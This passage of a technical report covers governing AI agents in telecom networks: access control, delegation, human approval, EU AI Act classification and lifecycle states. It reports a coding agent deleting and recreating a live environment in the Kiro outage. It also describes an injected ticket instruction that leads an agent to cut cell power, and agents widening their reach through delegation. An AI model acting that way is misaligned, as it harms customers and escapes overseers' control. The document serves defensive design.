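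Access can also be short-lived. The NGMN Alliance's advice to grant permissions just before a task and let them expire soon afterwards would work as follows at the railway station. The agent proves its identity to an authorisation service and names the ticket it is working on. The service issues a credential that covers the handover setting of two cells for one hour. When the agent calls the tool, software in front of the tool checks the agent, the action, the cell and the time, and records the decision. At nine o'clock the credential stops working, even if the agent has stalled or someone has copied the credential. (Removing an agent's access for good is a separate job that belongs to retirement.)

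The network equipment itself can be the last barrier to an agent's access. The IETF's Network Configuration Access Control Model (NACM), published in its current form as RFC 8341 in 2018, sets access rules for individual configuration items. It works with NETCONF and RESTCONF, two protocols that management software uses to configure equipment. A device that follows NACM places users in groups and gives each group an ordered list of rules. A rule can permit or deny an operation (create, read, update, delete or execute) on a specific part of the configuration. The device applies the first rule that matches.

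For the station agent, the first rule could permit updates to the handover setting of the two cells, and the second could deny every other change. If no rule matches, NACM's default settings permit reading and most commands but deny changes to the configuration. An operator setting up an inspection agent should therefore check commands as well as settings. A supplier may have added a command that resets a component, and the defaults would let the agent run it unless the supplier marked it as restricted.

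NACM is old and well understood, an advantage over most of the proposals for agents. But it was designed for users and management software, and it covers only part of the problem. It can control whether an agent may update a power setting, but it can't check whether the new value makes sense, count how many cells the agent has changed in the past hour, or track which task the agent is doing. Other software has to supply those limits.

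NACM applies its rules to the account that opened the session with the device. If agents send their requests through a controller that logs in under its own account, the device applies the controller's permissions to every request. The device's rules then treat an inspection agent and a configuration-change agent the same way, so the controller has to enforce each agent's limits itself.

### Effective authority

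An agent can also get around its limits without breaking them, by asking another agent to act. Its effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or by instructing other agents.

Suppose a supervisory agent has read-only access to measurements from the whole network, and a radio agent that follows the supervisory agent's instructions may change the transmit power of 500 cells. The supervisory agent can then change the power of those cells indirectly, by sending the radio agent a message.

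Let $P(s)$ be the permissions of the supervisory agent $s$, and let $D(s)$ be the set of agents that obey it. Its effective authority is the union of its own permissions and everything those agents can bring about:

$$E(s) = P(s) \cup \bigcup_{a \in D(s)} E(a)$$

The formula uses $E(a)$ rather than $P(a)$ because the radio agent may have sub-agents of its own, whose permissions count too. In the example, $P(s)$ contains no changes, while $E(s)$ contains power changes at 500 cells. If a core agent and a transport agent also obey the supervisory agent, their permissions join the union. The agent with the fewest permissions of its own can therefore have the widest reach in the network. An operator that assigned tiers from each agent's login would put that agent on the bottom tier, with the lightest checks. Hsu and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating delegation as a separate class of action,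 at the far end of their list.

The remedy is to make authority shrink, or at least never grow, as it passes from one agent to the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes well-formed delegation in these terms and traces every action back to a person, whose grant sets the outer limit. The last agent in the chain must hold a valid credential, and the particular action must also fall within what the person delegated.

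Let $G$ be the grant attached to a task. The authority available for that task is then the overlap between the grant and what the agents could otherwise do:

$$E_G(s) = G \cap E(s)$$

If the person who starts the task grants only reading, the overlap between that grant and the radio agent's own permissions contains no changes, so the agent must refuse to alter any cell. If the task is to repair coverage in one district, the grant might permit power changes at 12 cells for an hour. The supervisory agent passes that grant to the radio agent, which can then change the power at those 12 cells but not at the other 488. The radio agent's own permissions still cover all 500 cells, so it could alter any of them for a different task with a different grant.

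This works only if the software in front of the radio equipment checks the grant together with the radio agent's identity. If it checks only the identity, the agent again has access to all 500 cells. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program uses its legitimate access for someone who has no right to it. Surapani and colleagues see instructions hidden in documents or messages as a version of the same problem. An attacker who writes "reduce power on all cells in the north" in a customer ticket has no access to the network, but an agent that mistakes the text for an instruction uses its own access to carry it out.

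For this reason, Surapani and colleagues want the check at each tool call to cover where the request came from as well as who delegated it. A customer's ticket may be a good reason to investigate a cell, but its text should not be able to authorise a change. Checking origins is much harder than checking permissions because, by the time an agent proposes a change, it may have combined the ticket with measurements, a manual and another agent's report.

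Small grants can also add up. If each task permits changes at 12 cells, 42 tasks can reach all 500, and each task may look reasonable on its own. Surapani and colleagues name limiting this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A daily cap on the total number of cells changed would help, provided that it applies across all tasks rather than to each one separately.

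The union also omits the consequences of the permissions it lists. Hsu and colleagues point out that several agents can together do something that none of them could do alone. For example, one agent might be allowed to take a fibre link out of service for maintenance, on the assumption that a backup exists, while another is allowed to reconfigure the backup. If both act at once, a town loses its connection, although neither agent had permission to disconnect it. An operator has to test the agents as a group to find such combinations.

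### The Kiro outage

An AWS outage in December 2025 shows how much depends on the permissions an agent actually has. The outage involved Kiro, a coding agent Amazon had launched that July, and was separate from the much larger DynamoDB outage in October.

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's account of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper's article, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Employees also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

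Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that, according to a spokesperson, the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", though a senior AWS employee had told the newspaper of at least two such events.

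The argument resurfaced in March 2026. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference was deleted before a staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. However, a request for authorisation protects the system only if the person answering it has the authority to approve the action and takes the time to consider it.

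Kiro had no tier of its own on the four-tier ladder. It used an engineer's access, which was broader than anyone intended. A planner-executor would have had a separate identity and a short list of approved tools, which is unlikely to have included one for deleting a live environment. The four dimensions lead to the same conclusion. Whatever autonomy Kiro was meant to have, it was working on a live system and could take a destructive action without an independent check.

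Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, which is a good argument for applying the same limits to people and agents. The agent may still have made a difference, since an engineer might have looked for a less drastic repair. Outsiders cannot tell because Amazon's review of the incident is internal.

A written tier would not have helped either if the access settings behind it were wrong. The check that Hsu and colleagues propose compares the written policy with the actual credential to catch this kind of error. Amazon's published remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds a safeguard but does not necessarily narrow what the agent can do. A year later, AWS previewed separate identities for agents and rule checks on them, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (December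 2026).

### Fixed tiers or a decision for each task

Surapani and colleagues would put less weight on fixed tiers. They argue that software should authorise each tool call as it happens, instead of trusting an agent because it received a broad permission at the start. A fixed tier grants the same access regardless of the time or the urgency of the task. An agent that needs to change one setting once a month would hold that permission all month. The station agent needs write access to two cells for an hour, but a tier that covers all its possible tasks would give it far more access than that.

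That criticism is largely right, but granting access task by task also has drawbacks. Someone has to turn "fix the overload at the station" into a precise list of cells, settings and times. If an engineer does it, much of the time the agent saves is lost. If a language model does it, the risk moves from the agent that makes the change to the model that writes the grant. The grant may also be too narrow. If the cause lies in a cell that nobody thought to include, the agent has to stop and ask for more access. If that happens often, the people reviewing the requests may start approving them out of habit.

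One advantage of tiers is that people can understand them. An operator with several hundred agents can list which ones can change the network, test each tier against a known set of limits, and notice when an agent has more access than its tier permits. It would be hard to get that overview from a million separate decisions in a log.

The two approaches fit together if the tier sets the most an agent can ever do and the grant for each task sets what it can do now. Hsu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for platforms on which staff build many agents. The platform enforces a ceiling on all agents and records the narrower limits of each session.

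Bilal and colleagues offer a way to link the tier to the individual change. They give each proposed change a risk score:

$$\text{Risk} = \alpha \cdot \text{Blast} + \beta \cdot \text{Novelty} + \gamma \cdot (1 - \text{Coverage})$$

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect. Novelty measures how far the change departs from changes known to be safe, and coverage measures how well the available tests check the settings it touches. The operator chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and each tier has a score above which the agent may not act.

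This example uses invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a maximum score of 0.3. A familiar, well-tested change to two cells, with a blast of 0.1, a novelty of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.9, scores 0.13 and can go ahead. The same change to 500 cells, with a blast of 1, scores 0.58 and has to stop. A fixed tier alone would have treated both changes the same way, because the agent and the tool are the same.

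However, the formula can pass a change with almost no testing. If the coverage of the two-cell change falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its score rises only to 0.29, which still passes. An operator would do better to set a minimum for coverage as well, so that low scores on other factors cannot make up for missing tests. The weights would also need calibration against past changes and the incidents they caused, which Bilal and colleagues do not report doing.

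If an agent in a telecom network needs a new access grant for every task, a serious network fault may cut it off from the service that issues those grants just when it has a repair to make. Operators could let certain agents keep a few permanent permissions for this situation, such as permission to restore a device's last working configuration. Those permissions would have to be very narrow, because they would remain in force when the usual checks were unavailable.

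## Human approval: which actions wait for a person

An AI agent can have permission to take an action and still need a person's approval each time. Permission means that the agent's credentials and tools allow the action, while approval means that a person agrees to one particular use of that permission. For instance, a repair agent might have access to restart a function in the core network but have to wait for an engineer to approve each restart.

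Operators need to set an agent's access and its approval rules separately because they fail in different ways. Too much access may let an agent act without asking, while too many approval requests may lead reviewers to click "accept" out of habit. If an engineer accepts a change outside the agent's privilege tier, the software between the agent and the equipment should still block it, because approval should not widen access.

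### A rule for sorting actions

Whether an action should wait for human approval depends on four things. Its reach is the number of customers and services it could harm if it goes wrong, including through knock-on effects. Its reversibility is how quickly the operator can restore the service, which may take longer than restoring the old setting. The time available is how long the operator can wait before delay does more harm than a mistake would. Uncertainty is how much doubt there is about the diagnosis and the remedy's effects.

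An operator could combine them in this order:

1. If the action changes nothing, the agent goes ahead.
2. If the action affects few customers, software can undo it within minutes, and both the fault and the remedy are familiar, the agent goes ahead and people check a sample afterwards.
3. If the action fails any of the tests in step 2, a person approves it first. If it has a wide reach and is also hard to undo, a second person checks it.
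4. If waiting would clearly do more harm than a mistake, the agent may use a response that engineers approved in advance for that situation, or take a smaller, reversible step until someone answers.

Urgency comes last because most serious faults are urgent. An operator that considered it first would stop requiring human approval during outages, when diagnoses are least certain.

| Action | Reach | Undoing it | Time available | Uncertainty | Who decides |
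|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alarms | no effect on service | nothing to undo | not relevant | not relevant | the agent |
| Tilting one antenna slightly | users of one cell | reset the angle within minutes | minutes to hours | low in normal conditions | the agent, with later spot checks |
| Restarting a core function | up to everyone it serves | lost connections have to be set up again | often minutes | moderate, since the fault may return | an engineer, unless an approved procedure covers the case |
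| Changing routing between regions | several regions | difficult if engineers lose access to the routers | hours if planned, minutes in a failure | high, since traffic moves to other links | an engineer, with a second check |

The rule has to apply to batches as well as single actions. Setting the wrong tilt on one antenna inconveniences users in one cell, but repeating that error on every antenna in a city could do as much harm as a core failure.

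Restarting a core network function is the action whose need for human approval depends most on the circumstances. If the function runs in several copies and one has stopped responding, restarting that copy affects hardly anyone, and engineers can approve the procedure in advance. Restarting the only working copy disconnects everyone it serves, and their phones may overload it by all reconnecting at once. If the function has already failed completely, a restart can do little further harm to service, although it may erase evidence of the cause.

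A routing change can overload the links that receive the extra traffic and cut the connection engineers would need to reverse it. Many routers can restore their old configuration automatically unless someone confirms the new one within a few minutes. This makes a bad change easier to undo, but routing changes still affect enough of the network to justify asking a person first.

### Approving major changes or setting limits in advance

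In June 2026, Google Cloud, TM Forum and the operator Vodafone published a guide to networks that optimise themselves. According to Vodafone (2026), people define the agents' policies, goals and limits, and a person must approve any major change to the network. The stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions.

Google Cloud, Vodafone and TM Forum's guide *Self-Optimizing Autonomous Networks* is otherwise critical of manual control. It describes a "fragility trap" in which operators make fewer changes because changes cause most outages, which protects the service but locks in inefficiency. The guide proposes testing changes against a digital twin and a set of constraints until change becomes routine. A person would still approve major changes, where a wrong model or a missing constraint would do the most damage.

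*Operator-Controlled 6G* (Soldani, 2026) instead proposes that people set objectives, constraints and the thresholds at which an agent must escalate a case, without approving its individual decisions. This is mainly because a 6G network will produce more events and configuration decisions than any team can handle. Software would check significant changes on a digital twin before they reach the live network, and engineers would move from reacting to faults to supervising the system.

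A twin can be out of date, so Soldani's claim that it is a "deterministic safety net" that does not depend on the quality of the agent's model is too strong. The paper is more persuasive about a second danger, an agent that pursues its stated objective correctly but with unacceptable results. Such an agent might slow ordinary customers' traffic to meet a business contract, or save energy by degrading service in some regions. Soldani proposes building minimum service levels and fairness limits into the objective.

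The main weakness of approval by exception is that someone has to foresee the exceptions. A threshold based on dropped calls will not catch an agent that gradually moves capacity from villages to cities while calls continue to connect. An engineer who approved each step might also miss the shift, because every step would look small. A monthly comparison of service by region would be more likely to reveal it.

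The two positions can overlap in practice. An operator following Soldani could set a threshold that sends every routing change between regions to an engineer, which would amount to requiring approval for major changes. Vodafone's announcement does not define "major", and a narrow definition would leave most decisions to the agents. The positions differ in how they treat an action that nobody has classified. It waits for approval if the operator has listed what agents may do alone, and goes ahead if the operator has listed only the actions that need approval. For actions that change the network, waiting is the safer default, at least until the operator has a record of how the agent behaves.

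### Thirty thousand antenna adjustments

Some useful work involves too many actions for a person to approve each one. In January 2026, T-Mobile made roughly 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern, which left more than a million customers without power. At two minutes per adjustment, reviewing them all would have taken 1,000 hours of engineers' time, so finishing within the first hour would have required 1,000 engineers.

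Speed was important because a queue for approval would have delayed most of the antenna adjustments until they were useless. T-Mobile reported that 68% of affected customers had service again within an hour and 98% within eight hours, according to TmoNews' *T-Mobile Says Its Network, T-Satellite, and Response Teams Are Ready*. These are the company's own figures, and they do not separate the effect of the antenna changes from that of backup power or repair crews.

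PhoneArena's *T-Mobile wants to be the last network standing when things go wrong* reports the same problem during Hurricanes Helene and Milton, when more than 121,000 adjustments would have needed over 4,000 hours of review. Large crowds also create too much review work. T-Mobile counts more than 11,000 automated optimisations across 12 fan events in 2026, which would have needed about 30 hours of review per event.

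Operators are also losing the quiet hours when they used to make and check changes. Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026) reports that, according to T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, the company can no longer shut its network down from two to four in the morning because customers with wireless home internet expect service at all hours.

T-Mobile's system is a self-organising network that tilts antennas, raises power and redirects signals. Its job is much narrower than that of an agent that can choose among many tools, so its record does not show that a general agent could safely do the same. But it does show that people can usefully approve a plan in advance. Before a storm, engineers can decide how far an antenna may tilt, which cells must keep their coverage, how many neighbouring cells may change together and what result should halt the process. They approve one plan instead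 of 30,000 movements, and can spend far more than two minutes reviewing it. During the storm, they can watch the totals and deal with unusual cases.

Approving a general plan instead of each movement suits antennas because each movement is small and similar to the last. Routing changes between regions are rarer, so approving each one takes less work overall. They also vary more, so a general plan covers them less well.

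### What the reviewer receives

When a person decides, the quality of the decision depends on what the agent sends them. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) sets out a workflow for this. It is an Internet-Draft from February 2026, addressed to a network management research group, and was due to expire on 31 August 2026.

An engineer first creates an agent for a task by choosing a model, a prompt and any extra training. Software then collects measurements from the equipment and adds explanations from manuals and from YANG models, which formally describe the settings a device accepts. The agent uses this material to write a configuration and gives it a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100.

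Before an engineer sees the proposal, software checks that its syntax is valid and the agent has permission to make the change. If either check fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. The engineer receives the configuration together with the score, the data behind it, the agent's reasons and a forecast of what will happen without the change, such as a 20% rise in packet loss within ten minutes.

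The engineer checks whether the proposal meets the business goal and complies with the rules, looks for security risks, and notes any corrections. The engineer can then approve, modify or reject the proposal. The existing management system carries out approved changes.

Cui and colleagues define two sets of data for this exchange:

| Data | Contents |
|---|---|
| Agent's response | configuration, confidence score, reason for failure (unsupported task or unsupported supplier) |
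| Review record | task, generated configuration, confidence score, engineer, decision, modified configuration, time |

The draft requires a risk level in the review record, but the format has no field for one. It has no field for the agent's reasons either. Every field is optional, so a record can be valid without the name of the engineer who approved the change. An operator that adopts the format should require the engineer's name, the decision and the time, and add the missing fields.

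Most of the workflow assumes that an engineer reviews every configuration, but the draft's security rules allow three levels of approval. Low-risk changes may be approved automatically under a policy, medium-risk changes need a review, and high-risk changes need a person's approval and a second verification. The level depends on the scope of the change, the type of operation, the sensitivity of the policy involved, the confidence score and how often similar changes have needed a rollback. Rollback history is a useful addition to the four tests above because it shows how similar changes turned out.

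Using the confidence score requires more caution, because an agent that is confidently wrong could avoid human review if a high score lowers the risk level. It would be safer to let a low score trigger a review and give a high score no effect.

One of the draft's examples shows how a review can go wrong. A router is receiving more than 100,000 packets per second, and 95% of them are requests to open a connection, which suggests an attack. The agent proposes blocking two address ranges and scores its proposal 85. The engineer confirms that both ranges are blacklisted, judges the risk of blocking legitimate traffic to be low, and approves the proposal.

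But the accompanying text does not match the configuration. The text mentions a general limit on connection requests that the configuration lacks. The engineer's note refers to blocking connection requests from the two ranges, while the commands block all traffic from them that uses TCP, the protocol behind most web and email connections. The outcome could be harmless, since both ranges may deserve a complete block. But the fictional engineer has approved a description that differs from the commands, and a real engineer with a long queue could easily do the same.

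In the draft's second example, the review improves an agent's plan to move voice calls from a congested link to a backup. The engineer simulates the change, sees a risk of overusing the backup, and lowers its bandwidth limit from 500 to 400 megabits per second before approving the plan.

Both cases are illustrations. Cui and colleagues report no trial with engineers, so they have no figure for how many faulty proposals the checks would catch or how that number would fall as the queue grew. An operator should measure this before counting approval as a safeguard. It can put proposals with known faults into the queue, with software ready to block them, and count how many the reviewers accept at different times of day and at different volumes. The approval rate alone is not enough, because a 99% rate could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading the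 proposals.

Staffing also affects the result. Fierce Network reports that some operators expect to resolve 95% of trouble tickets without people, and that China Mobile cites a cut of more than 30% in back-office operations staff. At 95% automation, 10,000 tickets a month would still leave 500 for people, probably the hardest ones. An operator that cuts staff in proportion to automation may have too few experienced engineers to handle them.

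### Who answers for the result

The operator is responsible to its customers for the service, whether an engineer, a script or an agent made the change. The NGMN Alliance takes the same view of multi-agent repairs. An operator may recover money from the agent's supplier under their contract, but the customer whose calls failed has no contract with that supplier.

Inside the company, people should be responsible for the decisions they actually made. The accountable owner, the named person or team that answers for an agent, is responsible for its limits and for choosing which actions wait for approval. An engineer who approves a change is responsible for that approval if they had the evidence, the time and the authority to refuse. Someone who must clear 200 proposals in a shift has little real control over any of them, so most of the responsibility for a bad approval belongs to whoever designed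 the queue.

Approval by exception moves responsibility to the people who set the thresholds, because no engineer approves the actions an agent takes within them. If such an action causes an outage, the operator will need a record of who set each threshold, when and on what evidence, as well as a log of the agent's actions.

Soldani adds that operators often answer for software they do not control. Suppliers deliver much of a network as a closed package, and an operator that wants different behaviour may wait years for a new release. Soldani argues that operators should own the software that sets policy and directs automation. Soldani works for Rakuten Mobile, whose sister company sells such software, so this advice also serves a commercial interest. But even an operator that buys all its software can hardly answer for an agent whose decisions it cannot inspect or whose updates it cannot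 refuse.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as "high-risk" to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification.

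Soldani classes AI that manages mobile networks as high-risk because it runs critical infrastructure, but this classification is doubtful for most network agents. Soldani also argues that people can satisfy the oversight duty by setting policies and handling exceptions, which fits the text of Article 14 fairly well as long as they can actually intervene.

Annex III of the act covers high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add the condition that the company using the system must be one that an EU member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate directive. Public telecom networks are among the services that can qualify, but the same agent could be high-risk at a designated operator and not at another.

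The harder test is whether an agent is a safety component, which the draft guidelines define as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against events that would injure people or damage property. The guidelines distinguish this physical harm from a loss of service. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that handle trouble tickets, optimise the network or predict its load do not.

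The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, has since changed the law. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and automation. A system still counts as a safety component, whatever its intended purpose, if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

An agent that reads alarms for engineers or tilts an antenna to balance traffic is therefore very unlikely to qualify. An agent that restarts core functions or changes routing between regions is a harder case, because its failure could prevent a whole region from calling an ambulance. The wording of the exception seems to cover that danger. However, the draft guidelines focus on physical protection and give weight to backup systems, and a phone can often make an emergency call over another operator's network. That backup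 may fail if the phone still has a signal from its own operator and keeps trying to use that operator's broken core.

On balance, an ordinary network-optimising agent is not a safety component, but an agent that could cut off emergency calls might be. The regulation outranks the guidelines, so an operator should not rely on the word "optimisation" in a product description. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft treats the system's purpose as decisive and does not exempt a system just because a person is involved.

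Product safety law, which covers radio equipment, is a second route to high-risk status. The July regulation narrows this route by excluding products that need outside assessment only because of spectrum use or interference that does not affect health and safety.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026. The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026).

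According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the Annex III duties unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. An agent whose model, prompts and tools change every few months may soon lose that exemption. An operator that relies on the exemption will need a record of the agent's components on that date and of every change since.

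## Lifecycle stages, states and the agent's record

An operator that has to show what an agent consisted of on a particular date needs a record of it, which should begin before any of the agent's code runs. The record should also show what the agent is currently allowed to do, which depends on its lifecycle state. This state is easy to confuse with the agent's lifecycle stage.

A lifecycle stage is a period of work on an agent, such as design, testing, operation or retirement, and engineers use it to plan their work. A lifecycle state is the agent's recorded status, such as registered, active, suspended or retired, which determines what the agent may do now. The software that controls access to the network equipment uses this state to accept or refuse the agent's requests.

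An agent's lifecycle stage and its state can change separately. During its operation stage, an agent might be active on Monday, suspended on Tuesday and active again on Thursday. If engineers are testing its next version that same week, the agent is in two stages at once, although each version has only one state at a time.

### How a stopped agent can still act

Suppose engineers notice that an agent is lowering the transmit power of the wrong cells. They stop its process and mark it "suspended" on their dashboard. If that status only means someone is investigating, the agent's credential still works until it expires at midnight. Until then, a second copy of the agent or an attacker who has copied the credential can keep changing cell settings.

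A stopped process may restart. *Guidelines for Autonomic Service Agents* (Carpenter, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) advises that an agent should restart automatically after a fatal error, pausing first in case the error persists. That is good advice for a crash, but an agent that engineers stopped on purpose should not resume work. An agent therefore has to check its recorded state every time it starts.

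Suspending a supervisory agent is harder because it may already have handed out tasks. If it has told a radio agent to reduce power at 12 cells, the radio agent can finish that task after the suspension because its grant is still valid. The operator therefore has to cancel both the supervisory agent's credentials and the grants it passed on.

A team may also make the opposite mistake and treat an agent as harmless because it is still being tested, even though someone has given it a login for live equipment. The equipment accepts commands from that login whether or not the agent is in testing.

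Sun and colleagues propose that an agent's permissions should change with its lifecycle status. To apply this, the software that checks each tool call would look up the agent's state along with its tier and the grant for the task, and block any change to the live network unless the agent was active.

### Five models compared

The published models begin and end the lifecycle at different points, and some describe stages while others describe states. RFC 9222, a set of guidelines by Carpenter and colleagues, covers an earlier generation of agents that followed programmed rules. The O-RAN Alliance's onboarding process brings xApps and rApps into an operator's radio management platform. Sun and colleagues cover AI agents for network operations. The NGMN Alliance defines agent lifecycle management in a glossary, and Surapani and colleagues describe the states of an agent's identity.

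| Model | Stages or states | Begins at design? | Includes retirement? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9222, by Carpenter and colleagues | states: installed, instantiated, operational | no, it begins with finished software | yes, as removal | informational IETF document, not a standard |
| O-RAN application onboarding | stages: package check, catalogue entry, deployment | no, it begins with a finished package | no, removal is a separate task | industry specifications |
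| China Telecom draft, by Sun and colleagues | stages: registration and publication, deployment and operation, continuous operations, capability evolution, deactivation, retirement | no | yes | individual Internet-Draft, a proposal |
| NGMN Alliance definition | stages: creation, deployment, configuration, monitoring, update, retirement | roughly, since it begins with creation | yes | guidance from operators, not a standard |
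| Four-state identity model, by Surapani and colleagues | states: registered, active, suspended, retired | no, although some decisions come before registration | yes | proposal in an academic review |

Lifecycle models most often omit design. *Agentic Services Computing* (2025), a survey of agents as software services, includes design but omits retirement. Its four phases are design, deployment, operation and evolution. An operator needs both stages, because design decisions determine what it will have to dismantle later.

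The agents in RFC 9222 are management programs that run on network devices and negotiate settings with one another. Some may be little more than improved scripts. The operator first checks that the software is genuine and intact, then loads it onto a device, which makes the agent "installed". The agent becomes "instantiated" when it receives a mandate, an instruction that specifies which equipment to manage and what targets to meet. It is "operational" once the operator switches on its control loop. The operator can reverse each step by switching off the loop, revoking the mandate and removing the software.

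The distinction between installed and instantiated is also useful for AI agents, because installing a program does not assign it a task. An operator could install one fault-diagnosis program and run it as two agents, one for the north of the country and one for the south. Each would have its own mandate, record and state, so engineers could suspend the northern agent without stopping the southern one. Carpenter and colleagues also describe a manifest, which lists the equipment an agent manages, the measurements it monitors and the actions it can take. They do not specify a format for the mandate or the manifest.

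RFC 9222's approach to trust suits AI agents less well. In the first version of the infrastructure it describes, any agent whose device has joined the secure network may change any setting that agents share. Switching off an agent's control loop leaves both its mandate and the trust in its device intact. The model therefore has no way to suspend an agent by removing its access while keeping its record. RFC 9222 acknowledges that designers could add finer authorisation.

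The O-RAN onboarding process was designed for packaged applications. The supplier delivers a package, and the operator checks it, adds it to a catalogue and deploys it from there. An AI agent delivered as an rApp could enter a network in the same way. However, the operator checks only what the package contains at that time, and the agent's knowledge, memory and remote model may change afterwards.

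In the China Telecom draft, Sun and colleagues argue that managing an agent begins when it is published, because its parts keep changing. An operator that tracks only the code or the model version cannot reconstruct what the agent could do at a given time.

The draft covers nine areas:

- ownership and inventory
- the agent's components and configuration
- network data, knowledge and memory
- tools and links with other agents
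- identity and permissions
- quality of work
- behaviour, reliability and cost
- security and audit
- versions and retirement

For each one, Sun and colleagues suggest what the IETF may need to define or recommend. The draft is a good inventory of what to manage but gives little procedure. It does not specify who may move an agent to the next stage, what evidence that person needs or which measurements would be good enough.

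The draft's "Standards Track" label indicates only its intended status. Anyone may submit an individual Internet-Draft, and submission does not imply that the IETF agrees with it. This first version is dated 19 July 2026 and expires on 20 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

### One state diagram

The four-state identity model is the best basis for an operator's own rules, because it separates suspension from retirement, and retirement from deletion. Surapani and colleagues point out that an operator can then withdraw an agent's access without losing the records of what it did. The diagram below adds a route back to testing and a route out for agents that never go live. No standards body has adopted the lifecycle it shows.

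```
  design approved
        |
        v
+--------------+    activate    +-------------+
|  REGISTERED  | -------------> |   ACTIVE    |
+--------------+                +-------------+
   |        ^                      |       ^
   |        |              suspend |       | reinstate
   |        |                      v       |
   |        |     retest        +-------------+
   |        +------------------ |  SUSPENDED  |
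   |                            +-------------+
   | withdraw                          | retire
   v                                   v
+---------------------------------------------+
|                   RETIRED                   |
+---------------------------------------------+
```

| Transition | Who may trigger it | Evidence | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | accountable owner, with a reviewer from outside the development team | complete design record | new identity, with access for testing only |
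| Activate | owner, with the approval of network operations | test results for these exact components, and a stop control that works | those of the agent's tier, on a small part of the network first |
| Suspend | owner, any engineer on duty, or monitoring software | reasonable suspicion, with the reason on record | credentials and grants end at once, including grants passed to other agents |
| Reinstate | owner, with the approval of network operations | known cause, tested remedy, no untested components | new credentials, perhaps with narrower limits |
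| Retest | owner | changed component or unexplained fault | access for testing only |
| Retire | owner, with the approval of network operations | replacement in place or work no longer needed, and a list of everything that depends on the agent | all access ends for good, while the record remains |
| Withdraw | owner | failed tests or no remaining need | access for testing ends |

A registered agent may still need to see live data. In shadow mode, for example, it reads live measurements while engineers record its proposals without carrying them out. Its test access can include those measurements, but no tool that changes live equipment.

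Suspension should require much less evidence than reinstatement, because a needless suspension usually takes up some of the engineers' time, while a late one can leave customers without service. Surapani and colleagues list events that should end an agent's access. Of these, a leaked credential, a corrupted memory, a malicious instruction, an unusual pattern of tool calls or a change of model or prompt would justify suspending the agent, but the completion of a task should end only the grant for that task.

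Automatic suspension is risky if one faulty monitor can suspend every repair agent during a storm, because this can do the kind of damage that the premature health checks did in the DynamoDB outage. An operator can limit how many agents the software may suspend before a person has to confirm.

Stopping an agent halfway through a change is also dangerous. The NGMN Alliance wants an emergency stop to start an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the agent's data and logs. This seems to conflict with revoking the agent's credentials immediately, because an agent that loses access after changing 7 of 12 cells, for example, cannot restore the first 7. The operator can avoid the conflict by having separate software with its own identity restore the old settings, so that the suspended agent needs no further access.

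All short-lived processes that work for one agent should share its state. Otherwise, a new process could start with a fresh credential after engineers had suspended the agent.

### Design review before any code runs

The first transition depends on a design review. Surapani and colleagues want the operator to define the agent's owner, business purpose, environment, tools, risk class, logging and default limits before issuing any credential. For a network agent, the operator has to answer eight questions in this review.

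The agent's purpose should be specific enough for someone to tell later whether the agent is achieving it. "Improve radio operations" is too vague, but an operator can measure "find the likely cause of radio faults in the northern region within ten minutes". The reviewers should also ask whether fixed rules could achieve the same purpose.

**Who is the accountable owner?** The owner needs the authority to suspend the agent and a deputy who can do so at night. The operator should suspend any agent whose owner has left the role without a successor.

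The description of an agent's role should state where its job ends. For example, an agent that diagnoses radio faults might pass its findings to a repair agent but never choose the repair.

The reviewers should assign the agent to the lowest privilege tier that lets it do its job. They should also work out its effective authority and decide whether it may create sub-agents.

The record should name each tool the agent may use and the tool's version. Surapani and colleagues want a new approval or new limits whenever the agent gets a new tool or a supplier changes what an existing one does.

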